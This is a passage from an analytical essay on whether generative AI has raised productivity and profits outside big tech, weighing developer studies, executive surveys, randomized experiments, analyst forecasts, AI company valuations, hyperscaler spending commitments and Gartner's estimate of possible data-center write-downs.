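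This limits how much the J-curve can explain. For the statistics to miss half a point of growth every year for three years, uncounted investment would have to rise by 1.5 percent of business output, or very roughly $350 billion a year. That is about $2,600 for every private-sector employee, or more than a week of each person's time. Investment on that scale is conceivable at a bank that is rebuilding its operations around AI, but hard to believe across the whole economy when only about a fifth of firms in the Census survey use AI. The J-curve could easily hide 0.1 or 0.2 points of growth a year, but probably not a boom.

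A simpler kind of delay is also possible, in which companies haven't yet reorganized and there is no hidden output to find. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that most businesses using AI were still experimenting, and that getting the full benefit would probably take retraining, new management practices and costly trials. Daly likens using AI to check loan applications to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but leaving the factory floor unchanged.

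In February, Slok left open whether AI would follow a J-curve. He thought it depended on how much value companies create by using AI, because competition among developers was driving the price of their models toward zero. He argued that innovators in the computer age, by contrast, could charge high prices until rivals caught up. This is a good argument about who will profit, but it has little bearing on whether productivity will rise. If anything, cheap AI should help the companies that buy it, since they keep more of the gain. Slok also expected AI to assist workers in some sectors rather than replace them in every sector, which is compatible with either a J-curve or a small permanent effect.

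### Telling a delay from no effect

A flat productivity series fits both possibilities, so another flat year would do little to distinguish them. Slashdot reported that Brynjolfsson, who is more optimistic than Slok, wrote in the *Financial Times* in February that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The next two quarters were weak and the third was strong.

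The order in which industries improve would be more informative. If the gains are only delayed, the industries and firms that reorganized first should improve first, while those that barely use AI stay on their old trends. Professional services may already be improving this way. An August 2026 study summarized by ITIF also found that productivity grew faster from 2018 to 2024 at firms that had hired more AI specialists. The case for a delay will be weak if finance and education still show no gains by about 2031. That would be nine years after ChatGPT's release, which is as long as Solow's paradox lasted.

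Better data on uncounted investment would help sooner. A survey could ask companies how many hours their staff spend on AI training and on redesigning their work, and how that has changed since last year. If a J-curve is hiding output, measured productivity should be weakest where those hours are rising fastest. If companies are spending almost no time on this and productivity is still flat, there is no hidden output, and companies have either not begun to change how they work or found little reason to.

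## Why faster work may not raise a company's profits

Researchers who study single tasks often find large gains from AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from about 15 percent in customer support to 56 percent in coding. But most of a gain like this can be lost before it shows up in a company's accounts.

A hypothetical software company spends 20 percent of its revenue on programmers, who spend 40 percent of their time writing code. An AI tool cuts that time in half.

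- This frees 20 percent of the programmers' time, worth 4.
- Checking the AI's code takes 5 percent of their time, which leaves 15 percent, worth 3.
- Half of that goes into work that neither raises sales nor lowers costs, which leaves 1.5.
- The tool costs 1, which leaves 0.5.

The margin rises by half a point, but retraining staff and changing procedures could easily cost more than that in the first year. The company also gains the 1.5 only if it employs fewer programmers or sells more software. If it does neither, it still pays everyone's salary, and its profit falls by the 1 it spends on AI.

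### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

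The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By this estimate, AI use at the level the company had reached by April raised output by 46 percent. Developers gained only about 12 percent when they first adopted AI, and the rest came as they used it more.

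The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. Developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since that would have shrunk the median pull request, which instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

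Review became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having AI check the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Even so, changes labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a final decision.

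The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But security flaws and messy code can take much longer to cause problems. The burden on reviewers also extends beyond this company. In the developer survey *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 percent of frequent AI users said the tools hadn't reduced the time they spent on reviews.

AI spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the cost of one pull request, including AI, fell from about $710 to $360. But each developer cost nearly 6 percent more, and the number of people submitting code had grown by nearly half, so the company was probably spending more on code in total. Whether its profit rose depends on what customers paid for the additional code, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

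### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain into later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

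| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, while releases rose 30 percent. The 180 percent overstates the growth in total code because it is an average that counts every developer equally, and the least active developers gained most. With agents that work alongside a developer, commits rose 109 percent on average, but only 62 percent for the most active quarter of developers, who made more than three-quarters of all commits. Weighting each quarter of developers by its output lowers the average rise from 109 percent to about 70 percent.

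Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the formula is:

output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

In the model, extra input can replace very little human work, so doubling the input from its level before AI raises a stage's output by only 43 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by 59 percent. If AI helped only with writing lines of code, even infinitely many lines would increase releases by about 9 percent after the five later stages. Releases rose more than that because agents also help with some of the later stages. The model is highly simplified, but it shows how a huge gain at one stage can coexist with a small gain in finished products.

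Finished products also need customers. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. According to MIT Sloan, downloads didn't increase in step with releases either. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have found them.

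This evidence on demand applies only partly to the S&P 493. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large share of the industry, as Quartz (2026) points out. A bank's new fraud-detection program can save money even if nobody downloads it. But demand limits other kinds of work too. For example, a trucking company doesn't get more freight to carry by preparing its invoices twice as fast.

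The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues link the growth to accumulated use, though they can't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that early Claude Code users' gains jumped when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that practice matters less. A company that starts late can catch up quickly if better models are the main cause, but if the main cause is practice, most of the S&P 493 will need many months of heavy use to see a similar effect.

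### What executives report

Companies speak very favorably about AI to investors. Fortune cites a *Financial Times* analysis that found 374 S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls over a year, most of them in entirely positive terms. Executives are much more restrained when central banks and academics ask them about results.

The largest such survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how AI had affected employment and sales per employee at their companies over three years, choosing from five answers that ranged from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent.

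Although 69 percent of the companies used AI, 89 percent of the executives reported no effect on productivity, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. If a small effect is counted as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, the average productivity gain was 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percent a year, which is close to Acemoglu's low estimate for the whole economy. The average effect on employment was essentially zero.

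The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of about 2.3 percent. The executives' past forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been fairly accurate, but they had no comparable experience with AI to draw on. The question about past effects also misses savings that leave sales per employee unchanged, such as a smaller legal bill.

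Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American corporate executives, most of them finance chiefs, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). When asked directly, the executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. But their separate estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment implied that it had raised revenue per worker by only 0.6 percent.

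Baslandze and colleagues think much of the gap is a delay, since the executives expected the revenue-based gain to reach 1.8 percent in 2026, but that forecast can't yet confirm the explanation. Some of the gap may come from better work that customers don't pay more for, and some from saved time that nobody used profitably. The Decoder notes that gains in knowledge work are hard to measure, so managers can't act on them and they get absorbed into daily operations.

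A newer survey found that few employees use AI at many of the companies that have adopted it. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61 percent of service firms surveyed in New York and northern New Jersey in August said they had used AI in their business processes in the past six months, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Among manufacturers, the share rose from 26 percent to 51 percent. But at the median service firm using AI, only 17 percent of workers used it, and at the median manufacturer using AI, only 7 percent did.

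If each of those users gets 10 percent more done, total output rises by 1.7 percent at the service firm and 0.7 percent at the manufacturer, before subtracting the losses described above. Gains this small could explain much of the weak results even if the technology works.

The New York Fed also found little saving on wages. Only 4 percent of service firms using AI had laid anyone off because of it, and no manufacturer had. About 15 percent of the service firms had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, but 13 percent had hired more. Over a third had retrained workers. The bank reported no results on productivity or profit, so its survey doesn't show what companies earn from AI.

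### The 5 percent figure from 2025

Before these surveys, the best-known evidence on returns was a report that Project NANDA, a group at MIT, released in the summer of 2025. The group reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Its researchers had interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 responses from senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

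Much of the dispute is about the other 5 percent, which was the share of organizations that had successfully put a specialized AI tool to use. Success meant that users or executives thought the tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Only 20 percent of organizations had tried such a tool in a pilot, so the success rate among those that ran a pilot was 25 percent, a much less dramatic result than 5 percent. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the success rate among all organizations was 40 percent.

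Critics also objected that people at conferences aren't a representative sample, that the report rested on interviews instead of company accounts, and that a pilot may need longer to pay off than the researchers allowed. The group was also developing technology for AI agents, and its report recommended such tools. The figure describes early attempts with specialized tools in the first half of 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. Yotzov and colleagues provide better evidence that most companies had seen little effect.

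### Evidence on cause and effect

Surveys depend on executives' impressions, and simply comparing companies that use AI with those that don't can mislead because successful companies adopt it more often. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but those industries may have been growing faster anyway. A few studies have designs that deal with this problem.

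Fang and colleagues analyzed seven randomized experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The retailer used generative AI for some customers or products and its usual service for the rest. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent, while AI-assisted search and product descriptions added about 2 to 3 percent. AI-written advertising titles had no detectable effect. Customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings.

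The four successful uses added about $5 in sales per customer per year. With 200 million customers, that would be $1 billion in sales. If the platform keeps a 10 percent commission, it earns $100 million before paying for the AI. Part of the chatbot's effect also comes from offering customer service at all, because customers in the comparison group got no live help before buying.

This is strong evidence that AI can raise one company's sales, though the retailer is close to being a technology company. It is weaker evidence about the S&P 493 as a group, because if the customers would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the two companies' combined sales don't change.

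*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses data on more than 12,000 non-financial companies in the European Union and the United States. The researchers matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American companies' rate of AI adoption to predict the European company's. The matching criteria included sector, size, investment and management practices, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. A European company's luck or skill can't have caused its American peers to adopt AI, so using their adoption rate removes one source of bias.

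By this method, adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent without reducing employment, mostly at medium-sized and large companies. The result depends on the assumption that the American adoption rate is related to a European company's productivity only through AI. If companies of the same type were also buying better ordinary software, some of the gain attributed to AI would come from that software.

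A 4 percent rise in productivity may not raise profits much, either. The paper attributes the rise to more capital per worker, which the companies had to pay for. Workers at companies that adopted AI also earned higher wages.

In a Danish study cited by Yotzov and colleagues, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or employment as of 2024, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. They combined surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with official records, then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

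Chatbot users in Denmark saved about 3 percent of their working hours on average. Very little of that saving led to higher pay. The rest could have become profit for their employers, which the study didn't measure, but the workplaces showed no sign of needing fewer people. The results also predate the agents that both studies of programmers cover, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about AI in late 2026.

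In an early 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Quartz reports that METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered this evidence unreliable. He and colleagues also cite a study of a public-sector organization in which an AI coding assistant made no significant difference.

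The METR result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, and that remains a reason to distrust reports of time saved. Together, the studies contradict the strong version of "zero", that AI has caused no financial gain outside the seven companies that sell much of it. They don't show that AI has raised anyone's profit, because the researchers measured sales, output per worker and pay.

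### Whether business is mostly judgment

Slok has offered two explanations for the missing payoff. In October he compared AI to a powerful calculator and argued that companies run mainly on judgment. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, he wrote that AI doesn't understand accountability, trust, culture or "unwritten rules", and that these ultimately drive revenue and margins.

Current models can do more than the comparison with a calculator suggests. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare work by AI with work by experienced professionals, without knowing which is which. The tasks come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. In December 2025, the experts rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the professional's in 71 percent of comparisons. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2. Many of the tasks require judgment, such as deciding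 which facts matter to a client.

But every task in GDPval came with clear instructions and the necessary files. Employees often have to work out which task is worth doing, who needs to approve it and what a customer has left unsaid. GDPval doesn't test these skills, which are close to what Slok means by unwritten rules. Accountability is more a duty than an ability. A surgeon or an auditor has to answer for a mistake however good the software's advice was.

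Slok's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about bottlenecks. He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about programming, where human attention and judgment became scarce once code was easy to produce. But that company handed much of its reviewing to AI, which suggests that the tasks needing a human can change within a year.

A bottleneck also limits a gain without eliminating it. If the formula for software applied to a whole company, with judgment as the human part, unlimited cheap intelligence could raise output by at most 59 percent. Giving judgment three-quarters of the weight instead of one-quarter lowers that limit to 10 percent, which would still be a large payoff. For the bottleneck to explain Slok's claim of zero payoff, judgment would have to limit nearly everything a company does. That is hard to believe of claims processing, data entry or customer support, which account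 for much of the payroll.

Executives' limited use of AI gives the argument some support for now. Respondents to the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They would presumably use it more if they trusted it with much of their judgment.

### Regulation, privacy and old processes

Slok's other explanation, from June, is that companies in health care, banking, energy, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing must redesign their processes and meet privacy requirements. The Decoder quotes him as saying this could delay the gains "well beyond what the market currently projects". This would postpone the payoff, whereas a lack of judgment could limit it permanently.

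Banking is a poor example of regulation delaying AI adoption. The industry is heavily regulated, but its work consists largely of text and numbers, and it evidently adopted AI early. In the data of Yotzov and colleagues, finance and insurance is one of the two British sectors with the highest AI adoption. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 59 percent of American financial companies had invested in AI in 2025, compared with 48 percent in manufacturing and construction. Finance also had the largest revenue-based productivity gain, about 0.8 percent, twice the gain in manufacturing and construction.

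Manufacturing fits Slok's description better, but regulation may not be the reason. About half of the companies without AI in the New York Fed survey said it didn't suit their type of work, and more than a third were concerned about privacy, security or confidentiality. Baslandze and colleagues found that 42 percent of companies that hadn't invested in AI considered it immature. Privacy concerns and an untrained workforce came next, at 36 percent each, while only 4 percent named restrictions.

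These answers support Slok on privacy more than on regulation. The two overlap, since hospitals worry about patients' data partly because the law requires them to protect it. The survey questions were also about why companies hadn't started using AI, and regulation could matter more afterward, for example if a hospital buys an AI system and then spends two years testing it and getting it approved.

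In pharmaceuticals, the delay comes from how long a drug takes to develop. If finding a drug takes four years and testing and approving it takes eight, an AI system that halves the first stage shortens the whole process from 12 years to 10. The company can start selling the drug two years earlier, but a project that began in 2024 still wouldn't bring in any revenue until 2034. Flat profits in 2026 are therefore almost no help in judging whether such an investment was a good one.

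The best evidence for the part about old processes comes from the software company. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which wasn't distinguishable from no effect. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Banks, insurers and hospitals often depend on systems that are decades old, so their programmers may see gains closer to 12 percent. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* likewise finds that companies benefit more from AI when they also invest in software, data and training.

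Regulation probably isn't the main obstacle, because margins have changed little even in less regulated industries. Slok's own August figures show this for the makers and sellers of food and household goods and for the sector that includes hotels and clothing stores. Privacy rules for patients and bank clients can't explain a clothing chain's flat margin, though companies in these industries may have passed some of their savings on to customers because of competition.

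## What the prices of AI companies assume about their customers

If ordinary companies don't profit from AI, the shareholders of the companies that sell it have a problem too. Slok (2026), in *AI*, his note of June 30, argued that the value of AI companies "rests entirely" on the promise that margins in the S&P 493 will eventually rise. He reasoned backward from the share price:

- A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in the future.
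- AI companies can earn the profits behind today's prices only if customers pay them much more than they do now.
- Customers will do that only if AI raises their own profits, and they will slow their spending if it doesn't do so quickly.

The word "entirely" is too strong for most of the Magnificent Seven. If AI sales stopped, Alphabet would still sell advertising, Amazon would still run its stores and Microsoft would still sell office software. The word is much more accurate for a company like OpenAI, or one that only rents out computing for AI.

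Customers will keep paying for AI that doesn't raise their margins if they would be worse off without it. Banks have spent heavily on mobile apps for years because a bank without one loses customers, although an app gives no bank an advantage when all its competitors have one. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) reports that Goldman found a similar pattern with AI last summer, when corporate spending on it had jumped without a matching rise in earnings. But companies that buy something only to keep up have good reason to choose the cheapest adequate version, so their demand is a poor basis for very high share prices.

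### Who else could pay

The research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that the owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn a decent return. That is about $1.4 trillion a year over the six years from 2025, roughly what the S&P 493 earn in total. Could this money come from customers other than large American companies?

Consumers can pay for AI without making a profit from it. If 300 million people paid $20 a month, that would bring in $72 billion a year, or about 5 percent of what Gartner says the owners need. Advertising is a bigger source, but advertisers worldwide spend only a little over $1 trillion a year. Much of that already goes to Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, so an AI company that gains advertising revenue often takes it from another AI company.

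George Lee of Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in an interview published by the bank. He thought AI would have to create new sources of profit, because the existing profits that AI companies could take over, even added up industry by industry, would not be an adequate payoff.

Governments don't need a profit either, and a defense ministry may pay a lot for a small advantage. But the US federal government spends somewhat over $100 billion a year on all its information technology. Even if it tripled that budget and spent the whole increase on AI, it would supply about a seventh of the $1.4 trillion.

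AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest buyers of computing. Software Strategies Blog cites a Citi estimate that customers had signed contracts for about $1.7 trillion of future services from hyperscalers by the middle of 2026, up 151 percent in a year. Oracle alone had $664 billion. These contracts are evidence of demand, and they make a sudden collapse in revenue less likely. But Oracle's 2025 contract with OpenAI was reportedly worth $300 billion, and OpenAI can keep paying such sums only if its own customers or investors provide the money. Developers can therefore delay the moment when somebody has to profit from using AI, perhaps by several years, but their spending can't permanently replace spending by the final customers.

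That leaves businesses, though Slok's focus on the S&P 493 is too narrow, because private companies and companies abroad also buy AI. If businesses of all kinds supply $1 trillion of the $1.4 trillion, and the S&P 493 supply 30 percent of that, the S&P 493 would spend $300 billion a year, or about 2 percent of their sales. They would spend 0.03 percent at the rate of Ramp's median customer, and 1.3 percent at the level of its top tenth. To keep its margin at 10 percent while spending 2 percent of sales on AI, a company would need about 2 cents in savings or additional revenue for every dollar of sales. So a weaker form of Slok's argument holds, in which customers' margins needn't rise but their gains from AI must cover a much bigger bill.

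### What a five-year delay costs

Slok's main worry in June was that the gains would take five years to arrive instead of five months. If they did, the size of the fall in share prices would depend on the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking risk.

Suppose AI will eventually add $10 a year to a company's profit per share, permanently. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that gain is worth $10 ÷ 0.10 = $100 at the moment it starts. Its value today is lower, because investors have to wait:

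value today = $100 ÷ 1.10^(years until the gain starts)

If the wait is five months, the gain is worth $96 today. If it is five years, it is worth $62, which is 35 percent less. Only the part of the share price that rests on the gain falls by that much. The table shows the drop in the whole share price at different discount rates:

| Discount rate | A quarter of the price rests on the gain | Half | All of it |
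|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 35% |
| 12% | 10% | 20% | 41% |

Higher interest rates can make this worse. Lichtenberg reports that long-term rates in developed countries have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026. If investors raised their discount rate from 10 to 11 percent and also had to wait five years for the gain, its value would fall by 44 percent.

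"Five months" was surely not meant literally. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company that pays all of its profit to shareholders is worth 30 times next year's profit only if that profit grows by 6.7 percent a year forever. Profits more than five years away account for 86 percent of that price, so investors who pay it are already patient. If the growth started five years late, a fair price would be about 22 times profit, a fall of 25 percent. This calculation leaves out what a company spends while it waits. A hyperscaler has to replace its AI chips every few years, so if customers take five years to make good use of them, much of the first generation will wear out or become obsolete before it has earned its cost.

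Some of Wall Street's optimists also expect a long wait. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs compared AI to the personal computer, which brought significant productivity gains only after eight years and had its largest effect in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981, the payoff from AI would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034, which is close to Slok's slow case. Slok adds that share prices don't allow for such a delay, but he doesn't support this by working out what growth any particular price assumes.

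### When tokens become too cheap

Slok's second risk, which doesn't depend on timing, is that the cost of tokens could approach zero for most uses. If it does, he wrote, there won't be enough revenue for all hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surges.

The usual reply is that lower prices increase use, an effect called the Jevons paradox, which Slok himself saw at work in June. According to Rogelberg, he also applies it to jobs and expects AI to create more of them. If the price of a token drops 90 percent, use has to rise tenfold to keep revenue the same. If it drops 99 percent, use has to rise a hundredfold. Among Ramp's customers this fall, use grew just fast enough for spending to rise slightly.

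Whether cheap tokens hurt a hyperscaler also depends on why they are cheap. Suppose a data center costs $100 million a year to own and run. It produces 100 trillion tokens a year and sells them at $1.20 per million, for $120 million in revenue.

- A more efficient model produces three times as many tokens on the same chips, and the price falls to 40 cents. If customers buy all the tokens, revenue is still $120 million.
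- The same thing happens, but customers want only twice as many tokens as before. A third of the capacity stands idle and revenue drops to $80 million, which is less than the data center costs.
- Competitors build too many data centers and start a price war, with no gain in efficiency. At 40 cents, this data center earns $40 million even when it is full.

A fall in token prices alone is therefore weak evidence that the owners of data centers are in trouble. The price of an hour of computing and the share of chips in use would be better indicators. If demand surged and builders could not keep up, the price of computing would rise even as tokens got cheaper. Slok's scenario requires builders to add more capacity than customers need, as happened with railways and fiber-optic cables.

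One of his two risks would also make the other less likely. Nearly free tokens would lower the S&P 493's costs and help their margins. The customers' profits could then rise as he hopes, but many AI shares would still fall.

### Flat forecasts for customers, high prices for suppliers

In February, Slok published a chart of stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* reports that since April 2025, when President Trump announced broad tariffs, analysts had raised their forecasts for the Magnificent Seven considerably but left those for the S&P 493 basically unchanged. Slok concluded that analysts generally didn't expect AI to improve profitability outside tech.

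The chart in Apollo's *Investors do not believe AI will result in higher earnings* shows only the percentage change since April 1, 2025, in forecasts of earnings per share for 2026. A flat line means that analysts hadn't changed their forecasts, though they may have expected healthy growth all along. If in April 2025 they thought a bank would earn $10 a share in 2025 and $11 in 2026, and they still thought so in February, the bank's line is flat at zero even though its expected earnings per share grow 10 percent. Analysts could also have included a gain from AI in the original forecast. The tariffs should have lowered many forecasts, so where the line stayed flat, something may have offset them.

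The chart also stops at 2026, while most of the value of an AI company's shares comes from profits expected in later years. Analysts' forecasts for the S&P 493 haven't been very accurate this year. The group's profits were growing by more than 25% in October, though mostly because of chip suppliers and oil companies.

Still, the February forecasts raise the question of how AI suppliers can be worth so much if their customers get nothing. The valuations and the forecasts could both be right. Customers might replace $10 million of wages with $9 million of AI and pass on the $1 million saving through lower prices. The supplier would gain $9 million in sales, while the customers' profits would stay the same. The customers' gains might also come after 2026. Or AI companies might take revenue from existing businesses, such as software firms and consultancies, without making the economy as a whole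 more profitable.

Forecasts for the companies that would lose that revenue aren't falling, according to a note by Slok (2026) published on August 12. They should be falling if AI companies were going to take the revenue soon. Apollo tracks more than 200 listed software and white-collar service companies, and analysts expected only 10 of them to see declines in both revenue and EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) over the next two years. Requiring both to fall is a strict test, since AI could halve a company's growth without shrinking it. Still, the forecasts and the February chart together show little sign of new profits for AI's users or of large losses for the companies it might replace.

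These forecasts most likely conflict because nobody checks them against each other. One analyst covers chips and another covers hospitals, and neither has to check whether the hospitals' budgets can pay for the chips. Analysts also tend to wait for results before changing a forecast. The mismatch is a reason to distrust both sets of forecasts, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

### More than $3 trillion in commitments

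By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, mostly on AI data centers. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) breaks down this total, which comes from Bloomberg. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion in leases that haven't started yet and $1.9 trillion in other orders.

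The total is hard to compare with annual profits or spending because some leases run for 30 years. A company that promises to pay $1 billion a year for 30 years has committed $30 billion, but at a 10 percent discount rate those payments are worth only $9.4 billion today. The total also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer hardware and the rights to films and other content at Alphabet and Amazon. It leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), and Microsoft's order figures date from June. Bloomberg's July count of about $2.4 trillion didn't include Oracle, so the rise since then overstates how much the other four have added.

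Commitments matter to shareholders because the company can't easily get out of them. A hyperscaler with a 30-year lease has to keep paying even if customers lose interest, whereas one that builds year by year can stop. Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle, which reached that point first, expects positive free cash flow again in 2028.

### Gartner's estimate of possible write-downs

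Gartner's release of October 14 gives the most detailed public estimate of how much of this investment might fail to pay off. It says that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face impairment by the end of 2030 if the current pace of spending continues. An impairment is an accounting loss that a company records when an asset is worth less than its value in the books. The estimate rests on these figures for the whole world:

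| Through 2030 | $ trillion |
|---|---|
| AI capital spending, from 2025 | 7.5 |
| Revenue that data center owners need | 8.5 |
| Revenue that Gartner expects them to get, at most | 3.6 |
| Shortfall | 4.9 |

The needed revenue covers capital spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return on the investment. In *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong (2026) reports that Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion "by 2030", of which no more than 30 percent will count toward the infrastructure. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion is probably revenue for 2030 alone, and the $3.6 trillion is probably a total over several years.

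The shortfall is very sensitive to that 30 percent share. If the share were 30 percent every year, total AI revenue through 2030 would be about $12 trillion. If data center owners received 50 percent of that revenue instead, they would get $6 trillion and the shortfall would halve to $2.5 trillion. At 71 percent, there would be no shortfall. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, quotes Gartner as saying the share is low because most AI companies own little infrastructure. But those companies rent computing from the ones that do, and it is uncertain how much of their revenue they spend on it.

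The end date also makes the shortfall look worse. Gartner expects AI capital spending to approach $2 trillion in 2030 alone, and servers installed that year will earn nearly all of their revenue later. Gartner seems to allow for some of this, because its needed revenue exceeds capital spending by only $1 trillion, while a return of 12 percent a year on an average of even $2 trillion invested would come to more than $1.4 trillion over six years. It also says the 12 percent return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. In that case investors would be disappointed to get their return two years late, but they wouldn't have lost $4.9 trillion.

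Missing a 12 percent return also doesn't automatically lead to an impairment. Suppose equipment costs $600 million, lasts six years and loses value evenly in the books, so that its book value after three years is $300 million. Under American accounting rules, the owner first compares that book value with the total cash it expects the equipment to bring in, without discounting later payments. If it expects $330 million over the remaining three years, there is no impairment, even though equipment that earned at that rate from the start would return only about 3 percent a year. If it expects $240 million, it must write the equipment down to its market value and record a loss of at least $60 million. The $3.5 trillion is therefore better read as the value of assets whose returns could fall short than as a forecast of losses.

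Gartner thinks neoclouds, specialized companies that rent out AI computing, are in the most danger. It predicts that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). Hyperscalers have other businesses that could support their AI investments for years. That gives their shareholders some protection, but it also means profits from advertising or retail would be paying for data centers that don't earn enough.

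In May, Gartner (2026) said that businesses had yet to use their full spending power and called 2026 the turning point, so it isn't pessimistic about demand in general. It found that most businesses at the time preferred small projects that improved efficiency a little, which made it hard to prove that AI was worth the money.

### Why Hatzius expects a payoff

Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs was more hopeful than Slok. In October, two days after Slok wrote "zero", Hatzius told clients that AI investment "will ultimately pay off in terms of higher productivity and economywide profits." He expects part of the payoff to come through disruption in the labor market, which hurts the economy at first. Companies that need fewer workers save on wages right away, but the workers they let go spend less until they find other jobs.

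Hatzius has held this view for years, and it never included a forecast of quick profits. In October 2023, he and his team predicted that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023). In March 2026, he said in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Five-Minute Brief* (2026) that AI would help bring "a period of stronger productivity growth over the next decade." A flat year for the S&P 493 is weak evidence against such long-term forecasts.

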